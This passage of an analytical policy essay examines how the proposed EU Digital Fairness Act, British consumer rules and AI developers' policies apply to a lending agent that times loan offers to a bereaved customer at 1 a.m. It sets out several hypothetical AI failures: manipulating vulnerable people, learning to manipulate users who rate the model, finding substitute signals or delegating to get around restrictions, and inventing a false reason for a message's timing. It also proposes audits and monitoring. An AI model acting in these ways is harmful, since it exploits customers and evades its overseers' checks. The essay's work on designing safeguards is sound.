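The new wording also leaves unclear how much a regulator would have to prove. A court might accept that bereavement is the kind of event that impairs judgement, or it might require evidence that grief impairs judgement about loans, which hardly any researchers have studied. Either way, the regulator would still have to show that the practice was likely to distort the group's behaviour.

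### Whether an agent's message is an interface

Article 10 of the proposal would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, but the DSA's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the UCPD or the GDPR. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It would also absorb a separate rule on interfaces used to sell financial services at a distance.

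The proposal would also ban specific designs in all circumstances. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal's blacklist has 62 items, ten of which are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. These rules are much easier to enforce than a general ban because a regulator would not have to prove that a blacklisted practice changed anyone's decision.

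The original message to Maria does none of these things, but the agent's later replies might. If she declines the loan and the agent keeps asking her to reconsider, or suggests that a responsible mother would accept, its replies resemble two of the blacklisted practices.

The lender could object that the blacklist and Article 10 are about interfaces, and that a message isn't one. The DSA already defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. A chat window inside the lender's own app easily fits that definition. A text message or email is harder to fit, because it is something software sends, and the customer reads it in another company's program. But the agent that writes and answers the messages is software, and it may be the only part of the lender's business the customer deals with.

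It would be strange if a lender could avoid Article 10 by moving the same conversation from its app to text messages. Article 29 of the proposal would help only if the new digital rules already applied to the conversation, because, as Sibony and colleagues summarise it, the article bans any conduct that undermines compliance with those rules. Parliament could settle the matter by including notifications and automated conversations in the definition.

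Article 10 seems to have been written for buttons and menus, so it may not cover the timing of the 1 a.m. offer if the screen itself is fair. A regulator could argue that deciding when an app interrupts its user is part of "operating" the app. If a court disagreed, the general ban on unfair practices would still apply to the timing, but its problems of proof would remain.

Courts would also have to decide what "manipulate" means. The phrase "or otherwise materially distort" suggests that the drafters see manipulation as one way of distorting behaviour. If so, influence that changes nobody's decision would not count, although Susser and colleagues think it can still be manipulation.

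### Advertising and sensitive data

Article 12 restricts advertisements that a trader targets by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It forbids such targeting if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. For adults, it forbids the use of the GDPR's special categories of data. The DSA already has similar limits for advertisements on online platforms, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 12 would extend them to other traders. Not being a platform would therefore no longer exempt a lender that messages its own customers.

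It would usually also escape because the special categories do not include bereavement, divorce or debt. They cover health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data.

There are exceptions, because the Court of Justice reads the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. By the same logic, a payment to a Jewish or Muslim funeral director might reveal Maria's religion, and regular payments to a grief counsellor might reveal something about her health. Her husband's illness would not count as his own health data, since the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. These exceptions would make protection depend on incidental details of the payment record, such as whether a widow used a religious or a secular funeral director.

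The laws therefore treat the same life events quite differently:

| Event | Listed vulnerability under the AI Act, point (b) | DFA, Article 5(3) | Sensitive data under DFA, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | No, though resulting poverty may count | Very likely | Only if the data reveal something else, such as religion |
| Divorce | Probably not, with the same exception | If it is serious enough to impair judgement | Only if the data reveal something else, such as sexual orientation |
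| Over-indebtedness | Yes, according to the guidelines | If it is serious enough | No |
| Job loss | Unemployment may count | If it is serious enough | No |
| Cancer diagnosis | Possibly, as a disability | Very likely | Yes |

Article 12 could have gone further. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal omits that ban, which is surprising because the Commission's explanatory memorandum describes its mandate as tackling online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". Without the ban, a regulator would have to challenge Maria's message under the general rules and prove the distortion case by case.

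### Personalised prices and "reasonable certainty"

The proposal does protect vulnerable adults from some personalised prices. Article 13 forbids traders to use profiling to set a price in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. There would be a good case for applying it if the lender normally charged people with Maria's credit history 30% a year, but charged her 40% because its system had learned that newly bereaved people will accept that rate. The article doesn't apply if the lender charges her the usual 30% and only chooses when to contact her. The draft would protect her more clearly from a worse price than from a better-timed sales pitch, even though the pitch may cost her more.

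"Reasonable certainty" could make Article 13 narrow in practice. In the earlier hypothetical search for bereaved customers, only 450 of the 2,440 people the system flagged were bereaved, which is far from certainty. The lender could add a second signal, such as the end of a partner's wages. If that signal were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first signal's, about 405 bereaved customers and 40 others would trigger both, as Maria did. About 91% of the people flagged by both signals would therefore be bereaved.

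Real signals are rarely independent, so 91% is optimistic. But the calculation shows how much could depend on how a company builds its system. A company that combines its signals into a "recent death" tag would find it hard to deny what it knew. One that feeds the same signals into a model and stores only a predicted chance of sale could claim that it was never reasonably certain of anything. If courts accepted that claim, Article 13 would give customers the least protection from systems that companies themselves poorly understand.

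Under Articles 12 and 13, traders also don't have to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This answers part of CIPL's objection about data collection. Given the gaps in the AI Act and the GDPR, such rules aren't redundant for customers like Maria, contrary to CIPL's claim.

### Agents that buy and agents that sell

Article 26, the part of the proposal that deals most directly with AI agents, would apply to traders that offer consumers buying agents, meaning software that can conclude contracts for them. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, or none, and could change this choice at any time. Dolejš adds that the definition of this software isn't tied to the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it could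 also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

A stricter rule applies if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm anything. Legal 500 describes this as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". Dolejš quotes the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work on AI agents the impact assessment cites, as hoping the duty will stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

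None of this applies to Maria's lender, because Article 26 doesn't cover financial services. Even if it did, the rules still wouldn't apply, because the agent works for the lender and makes no purchases on Maria's behalf.

The rule on conflicts would matter more for other purchases after a death. If a shopping assistant learned of the funeral and proposed an expensive memorial from a company that pays it commission, it would have to disclose the commission and wait for the customer to agree. That would prevent a sale without the customer's knowledge, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that it might not change many decisions. As Legal 500 describes it, Article 26 would not stop the assistant from proposing the memorial when the customer is most vulnerable.

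Two other provisions are more useful against agents that sell. The proposal says that continuing to use a service can be a "transactional decision", so a regulator could act against an agent that manipulates Maria into staying in a conversation, even if she never borrows. Article 17 recognises that some AI interactions, like autoplay and endless scrolling, can encourage compulsive use, but it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have deliberately tested on them, and says the Commission rejected switching such features off by default partly because doing so would disrupt business models. The objection is especially strong in Maria's case, because a newly bereaved customer is unlikely to go through her lender's settings.

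### Fines and the negotiations ahead

The Commission chose a regulation partly so that it could enforce the rules itself. It could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU. When national authorities handle a cross-border case together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A lender with customers in only one country would normally deal with its national regulator. Countries could keep stricter rules on financial services, so Maria's protection would still depend partly on where she lives.

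Reactions to the proposal have been mixed. BEUC supported it in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, published the day before the proposal, and argued that lawmakers must set clear limits when websites exploit people's vulnerabilities. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Busch calls the draft the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. His first impression is that it fits well with the DSA and the AI Act and closes gaps between them. Judging by Maria's case, the draft closes some of these gaps but not the one for advertising based on grief or debt.

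The journalist Ingo Dachwitz is much harsher. In *Eine verpasste Chance* ("a missed chance"), Dachwitz (2026) accuses the Commission of making a few isolated fixes while leaving people unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data. This criticism applies more to a company that buys a list of the recently bereaved than to Maria's lender, which learned of the death from its own accounts. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Stroebele Romero (2026) points out that some of the limits would protect only minors and that one rule could become the next cookie banner.

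Before the text appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, agreed in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention, but used the paper's subtitle to ask lawmakers to get "the balance right". Companies will probably resist bringing back the wider ban on advertising. They could fairly ask how they can recognise a vulnerability without looking for it. One answer would be to follow Article 13 and apply the ban only to sellers who already know about a vulnerability, which would cover a lender that has tagged Maria as bereaved.

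Parliament and the Council now have to agree on a text, and either could change any of these articles. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, and all of them would bind companies by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable cited in Busch and colleagues' briefing. Until then, Maria would have to rely on the UCPD and the AI Act.

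## Turning the standards into limits on AI agents

Courts and philosophers still disagree about what "pressure" and "exploitation" cover, so Maria's lender can't program its agent simply to avoid them. Designers can turn most of the standards into specific rules, such as never sending a loan offer after 9 p.m., though each rule will miss some conduct that the standard prohibits and block some that it allows.

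### Rules for the agent and checks for the auditor

| Standard | Rule for the agent | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Misfortune known to the trader (UCPD) | Signs of a death, divorce, illness or missed payment may not trigger a sales message | How often bereaved customers appear among those contacted |
| An unusual time (*Odorizzi*) | No sales messages between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. | The time each message went out |
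| Insistence on finishing at once (*Odorizzi*) | If the lender made first contact, no signature until the next afternoon | The gap between first message and signature |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Every message gives the true reason for its timing | The stated reason against the system's own record |
| Warnings about delay (*Orange Polska*) | No deadline unless a law or contract sets it | Whether the same offer is still open the next day |
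| Independent advice (*Etridge*) | Name a free adviser with no ties to the lender before asking for a decision | Payments between lender and adviser |
| Harm the customer can't avoid (FTC) | Cancelling takes no more steps than borrowing | Attempts to cancel by test customers |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Cancelled and regretted loans count against the agent in training | The training formula, and results for each hour |

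Ordinary software should enforce rules about hours and waiting periods by checking each message before the lender sends it. Instructing the language model to follow these rules is less reliable, because it may misinterpret the instruction or stop following it in a long conversation. Appeals to guilt and false urgency are harder to catch with fixed rules. A second model can search the transcripts for them, provided people regularly check its accuracy on loan conversations.

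A night-time limit has a precedent in the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which bars sales calls to American homes before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. unless the person has agreed to them. The rule doesn't cover notifications from a lender's app, so a designer would have to adopt the limit voluntarily.

In many systems, the rule about stating a reason is hard to follow because one program picks the customer and the hour, and a language model then writes the message. If Maria asks why the lender is writing to her now, the model may not have the reason and could easily produce a false, harmless one. The scheduling program therefore has to pass on a record of why it acted. If it learned the hour by trial and error, the honest answer is that it predicted she was most likely to accept at 1 a.m. The experiments on disclosure suggest that telling customers this might not change many of their minds. The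 disclosure would still give the auditor a statement to check against the system's records, and few managers would want to approve it.

Some deadlines are real, such as the one for British bereavement payments, and a message to a widow that left it out would serve her badly. An auditor can test whether a lender's deadline is real by posing as a customer, letting the deadline pass and asking for the same loan the next day.

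Referral to an adviser works best with a waiting period, since few debt charities take calls at 1 a.m. Easy cancellation helps less if the customer has already spent the money, since a British borrower who withdraws from a loan must repay it within 30 days.

### What already binds a company that sells with an AI agent

Consumer law binds Maria's lender whichever model it uses. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that a business is as responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplies the agent, and can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA expects the business to test the agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience review its work regularly, and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with vulnerable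 customers. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC, points out that the guidance is not legally binding, but the legislation behind it is.

The CMA's guidance has little on timing. For an agent that runs a marketing campaign, it recommends checking that prices are accurate, paid endorsements are labelled and offers are genuine. The 1 a.m. message would pass all three checks. The CMA's longer guidance on unfair practices is more useful to a designer because its examples cover mourning and late-night contact.

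British lenders also have to follow the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and monitor how their customers fare, including vulnerable ones. The duty is the existing rule that comes closest to requiring an audit of the 1 a.m. offer, because a lender can't monitor how customers fare by counting completed loans.

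A company that rents a model also agrees to the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers from using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. OpenAI could cut off a lender that broke this rule, but no one else could enforce it, and OpenAI may never learn who receives the lender's messages. If a lender runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the only developer terms it must follow are those in the model's licence.

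Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. These bind the seller only indirectly, by limiting what the model will do for it. OpenAI reorganised its version, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should keep what a person told it separate from what it inferred, and answer questions about how it used that context fully and accurately. These rules fit Maria's case, because she never told the lender that her husband had died. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

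OpenAI has long had a red line against using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. Within the limits OpenAI sets, instructions from the business that deploys the model outrank those of the person talking to it. Under a new passage, the model should consider how someone might feel about a choice after more thought, as with an angry email that the sender later regrets. By that reasoning, an agent could suggest that Maria wait a day before deciding on the loan.

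The protection against sales talk is narrower. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other AI developers. In one example, a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight, and the model should tell them that the free plan may be enough. The rule does not expressly require the same candour when a lender deploys the model and Maria says she is short of money.

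The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more explicit about businesses, which may restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not turn it against those customers. Claude should not use false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation to manipulate people against their interests, even if a business tells it to. The constitution also includes a test similar to the hidden-influence account. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out, it has probably begun to manipulate them.

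Both documents govern what a model writes or does, so they may not cover the most important decision here, which is whom to contact and when. A request for a short, accurate loan offer gives a model no reason to refuse, and the request may not mention that another program will send the offer to a widow at 1 a.m.

Other commitments concern far larger dangers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, the points at which it considers stronger safeguards. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code is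 concerned with the distortion of behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. Neither document binds lenders, and a lender could treat thousands of widows badly without coming near either threshold.

OpenAI's rules for advertisements in ChatGPT deal with Maria's situation much more directly. Its *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November, prohibit advertisements in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. American advertisers need OpenAI's case-by-case approval to promote personal loans, and advertisers elsewhere need its special approval. An advertisement may not link straight to a messaging chat, so a lender couldn't take someone directly from ChatGPT into a conversation with its own agent. But a passing reference to a sensitive matter doesn't necessarily keep advertisements out, so a widow who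 briefly mentions her husband's death while asking about budgeting might still see one.

These rules apply to a company only when it advertises in ChatGPT, so they do not cover a lender that uses an OpenAI model in its own app. OpenAI can also change them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, less than two years before the company announced its first ad test.

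### Auditing the 1 a.m. offer

Suppose an auditor takes 30,000 customers whose records resemble Maria's and randomly assigns 10,000 to each of three groups. One group gets no message, one gets the loan offer at noon, and one gets the same offer at 1 a.m. All the figures are invented, and the borrowing rates match those in the original case.

| | No message | Noon | 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 | 200 | 500 |
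| Cancelled within 14 days | 5 | 20 | 185 |
| Extra loans, compared with no message | – | 150 | 450 |
| Extra cancellations, compared with no message | – | 15 | 180 |

Moving the offer from noon to 1 a.m. adds 300 loans and 165 cancellations:

(180 − 15) / (450 − 150) = 165 / 300 = 0.55

The later hour therefore adds 55 cancellations for every 100 loans it adds (margin of error about 46 to 64), while the noon message adds only 10. A lender that looked only at its night-time customers would see 185 cancellations among 500 loans, or 37%. That figure understates the problem because it includes people who would have borrowed anyway.

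The auditor assigned the hours at random, so differences between the customers can't plausibly explain results this large. The hour caused both the added loans and the added cancellations. The night-time borrowers cancel far more often than the noon borrowers, which weakens the lender's possible defence that 1 a.m. was simply the first quiet moment people had to think about money. If that were the whole story, both groups should be about equally happy with their loans.

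The audit doesn't show that 55% of the people who borrowed because of the hour cancelled. Some of the added cancellations may come from people who would have borrowed at noon and kept the loan, but who borrowed more at night and then changed their minds. Cancelling also isn't the same as regretting the loan, since one customer might cancel because they found a cheaper loan, and another might keep a loan they regret because they have spent the money.

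It also can't show that grief was the reason, because everyone in the test resembled Maria. The auditor would have to repeat it with customers who had not lost anyone. If they cancelled just as often, the lender would have a reason to stop sending anyone loan offers at night. If the increase was much larger among the bereaved, a regulator would have the evidence about a targeted group that it now lacks. Either way, no law sets a number of cancellations at which persuasion becomes manipulation.

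The same figures show how to write a better training objective, and how easily a designer could get it wrong. Suppose the agent earns a score for its extra loans:

score = loans kept − λ × loans cancelled − μ × loans kept but regretted

Here λ and μ are the penalties for a cancelled loan and a regretted one, measured in kept loans. If μ is set to zero to leave out regret for now, noon scores 135 − 15λ and 1 a.m. scores 270 − 180λ. If the designer only stops counting cancelled loans as sales, λ is zero and 1 a.m. still scores higher, 270 to 135. The agent chooses noon only when λ is above 135/165, or about 0.82. At λ = 1, noon scores 120 and 1 a.m. scores 90.

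The lender could include regret in the agent's score by asking a random sample of borrowers three months later whether they would take the loan again. The agent should have no part in that survey or in handling cancellations, since models trained on users' ratings have learned to manipulate the users who give those ratings. Even then, the agent might discover that the customers least likely to lower its score are those who have already spent the money and can't afford to cancel. The lender therefore needs fixed limits on whom the agent may contact and when, even if the score includes a penalty.

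### The ethics of running the test

In the audit, 10,000 struggling customers receive costly loan offers at an hour the auditor suspects is bad for them. In the invented results, 135 more of them still have a loan after two weeks than would have if they had received the offer at noon.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the lender was already doing. If it sent every offer at 1 a.m., the test moves two thirds of the customers to something safer. If it had never written at night, the test creates the risk it is meant to measure. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection seems mistaken when a company is already using the worse policy without checking it, but it is more reasonable when one option looks harmful from the start.

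The test could also be much smaller. With about 600 people in each group, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in borrowing as large as this one, and about the same chance of detecting the difference in cancellations. Moving 600 people to 1 a.m. would add about 18 loans instead of 300. The estimate of cancellations per added loan would be very rough, but the auditor doesn't need a precise one just to decide whether to stop. If the lender's agent already varies its hours at random, the auditor may be able to use existing records without exposing anyone new.

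Getting consent is difficult because explaining the test's purpose in advance would change how people respond. The lender can still tell everyone afterwards, waive the interest for anyone in the night-time group who wants to leave the loan, and let them repay the principal gradually. It should agree with an independent reviewer on when to stop the test before it sends the first message. The CMA recommends tests of this general kind, such as comparing two versions of an agent, to check and improve the agent's performance. A lender that judged such a test only by the number of loans taken out would conclude that it should message everyone at 1 a.m.

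### Whether an agent can be loyal to buyer and seller

Penalising cancellations still lets the lender trade Maria's interests for profit, because the lender sets the size of the penalty. A duty of loyalty would forbid that trade. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put someone else's interests first. Balkin compared online companies to professionals because people depend on both and can't easily see how either uses their confidential information, though he expected the companies' duties to be narrower. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued for a broader rule that would bar companies from processing data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them with their information.

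Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders. They doubted that anyone could be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company makes money by exploiting users' data. They also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting what dominant companies may do.

Courts have been reluctant to find such a duty in ordinary sales. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who had arranged loans for customers and taken commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer won separately because his credit agreement was unfair, partly due to an undisclosed commission equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. Maria's lender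 has an even more obvious interest of its own than the dealers did.

The design of current models also tends to favor the seller. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, a customer asks a fictional shop's agent about competitors, and the agent steers the customer back to the shop's products without disparaging the competitors, as most people expect a shop assistant to do. Cornelißen notes that under the new version, preferences a model infers from context can never override explicit instructions from someone with equal or higher authority. If the agent inferred from Maria's remarks that she would rather wait, that inference alone would not allow it to disobey an explicit instruction to ask for a decision tonight.

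One AI agent can serve both sides when they want the same thing, such as a correctly completed form. It can't get the best price for both, and it can't advise Maria impartially on whether to borrow at all if its score depends on her answer. Similarly, many American states let one real estate agent act for both buyer and seller if both consent, but that agent generally can't advise either of them on how to get a better price from the other.

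A narrower duty might suit lenders better. Maria's lender could keep selling loans, but it could not use what it learned from her account to her disadvantage. This would allow the noon mailing and the pension message but forbid the 1 a.m. loan offer, because the system used her payment records to choose that hour, even if nobody knew why it worked. An auditor could test compliance by hiding the personal data from the agent for a random group of customers and checking whether they fared better than the rest. Cornelißen describes a similar principle in the new Model Spec, under which users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

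### Workarounds, buyers' agents and costs

An agent barred from using one signal may still infer the same information from others. In the earlier hypothetical, 1% of all customers but 30% of those contacted at 1 a.m. had recently been bereaved. Suppose the lender deletes funeral payments and partners' wages from the agent's data, and the 30% falls to 12%. That is still 12 times the share among all customers, so the agent has probably found a substitute in its other records. The lender could spend years banning one substitute after another. It would do better to stop the agent from choosing the hour, and either pick a permitted hour at random or ask customers which they prefer.

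An agent that can't choose what hour to send a message may learn to exploit something else, such as the day after a failed payment or the number of reminders. It could also hand a forbidden task to another program. Mowshowitz welcomes a note in the new Spec that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, but an auditor shouldn't rely on models following it. One safeguard is to keep a small random group of customers, perhaps one in twenty, whose messages the agent can't tailor or time. If the agent's choices lead to many more cancellations per added loan than in this group, it has found a new way to sell loans that people don't want. The comparison should run continuously, because a supplier can change the underlying model at any time.

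Customers might defend themselves with their own agents. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* describes possible markets in which customers' and merchants' agents deal freely with each other, and in which customers can hide their identity. Maria's agent could hold the lender's message until morning, compare the offer with a credit union's, and work out the total repayment. It would be most useful if she had set it up while her husband was alive, with an instruction never to let her borrow on the day of an offer. British banks already offer something similar to gamblers. Monzo customers can block betting payments, and the block stays on for 48 hours after they ask to lift it.

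This protects people who plan ahead, but people in sudden trouble often haven't. A lender can also reach Maria through its own app, where her agent may not see the message. Sellers' tactics can also work on buying agents. In 2025, Microsoft researchers ran a simulated marketplace in which shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, and manipulative messages swayed some of them. The models have improved since, but so have sellers' agents. An agent that earns commission from lenders would recreate the conflict of interest it was supposed to remove, although the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make some buying agents disclose such conflicts.

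The rules cost money, which would burden small lenders most. A limit on hours takes little programming, but an experiment with a control group needs staff who understand statistics. A supplier that rents the same agent to hundreds of lenders could build in the limits and pay for one audit of the shared system. Each lender would still have to check its own results, since the CMA holds the business responsible.

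The larger cost is lost sales. In the audit, a lender that gave up the 1 a.m. offer would have 135 fewer kept loans for every 10,000 people contacted, and some of those borrowers may have been glad of the money. A rival that still sent offers at night would win some of that business, which is a reason to apply the rule to every lender rather than make it voluntary.

Broad limits can also block useful messages. OpenAI bars government bodies and debt assistance companies from advertising in ChatGPT, even when a government advertisement only gives information about public services. A pensions office therefore can't advertise survivors' benefits there to anyone. ChatGPT can still explain the benefits to a widow who asks, but not everyone knows to ask. The caution is sensible because political messages can pass as public information and some debt companies exploit their clients.

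A lender can allow such messages by limiting its ban to sales. To keep its agent from using a pension notice to start a sale, the lender could bar it from offering loans in that conversation or for 30 days afterwards. The auditor would then check whether people who received the notice later borrowed from that lender more often than similar people who did not receive it.
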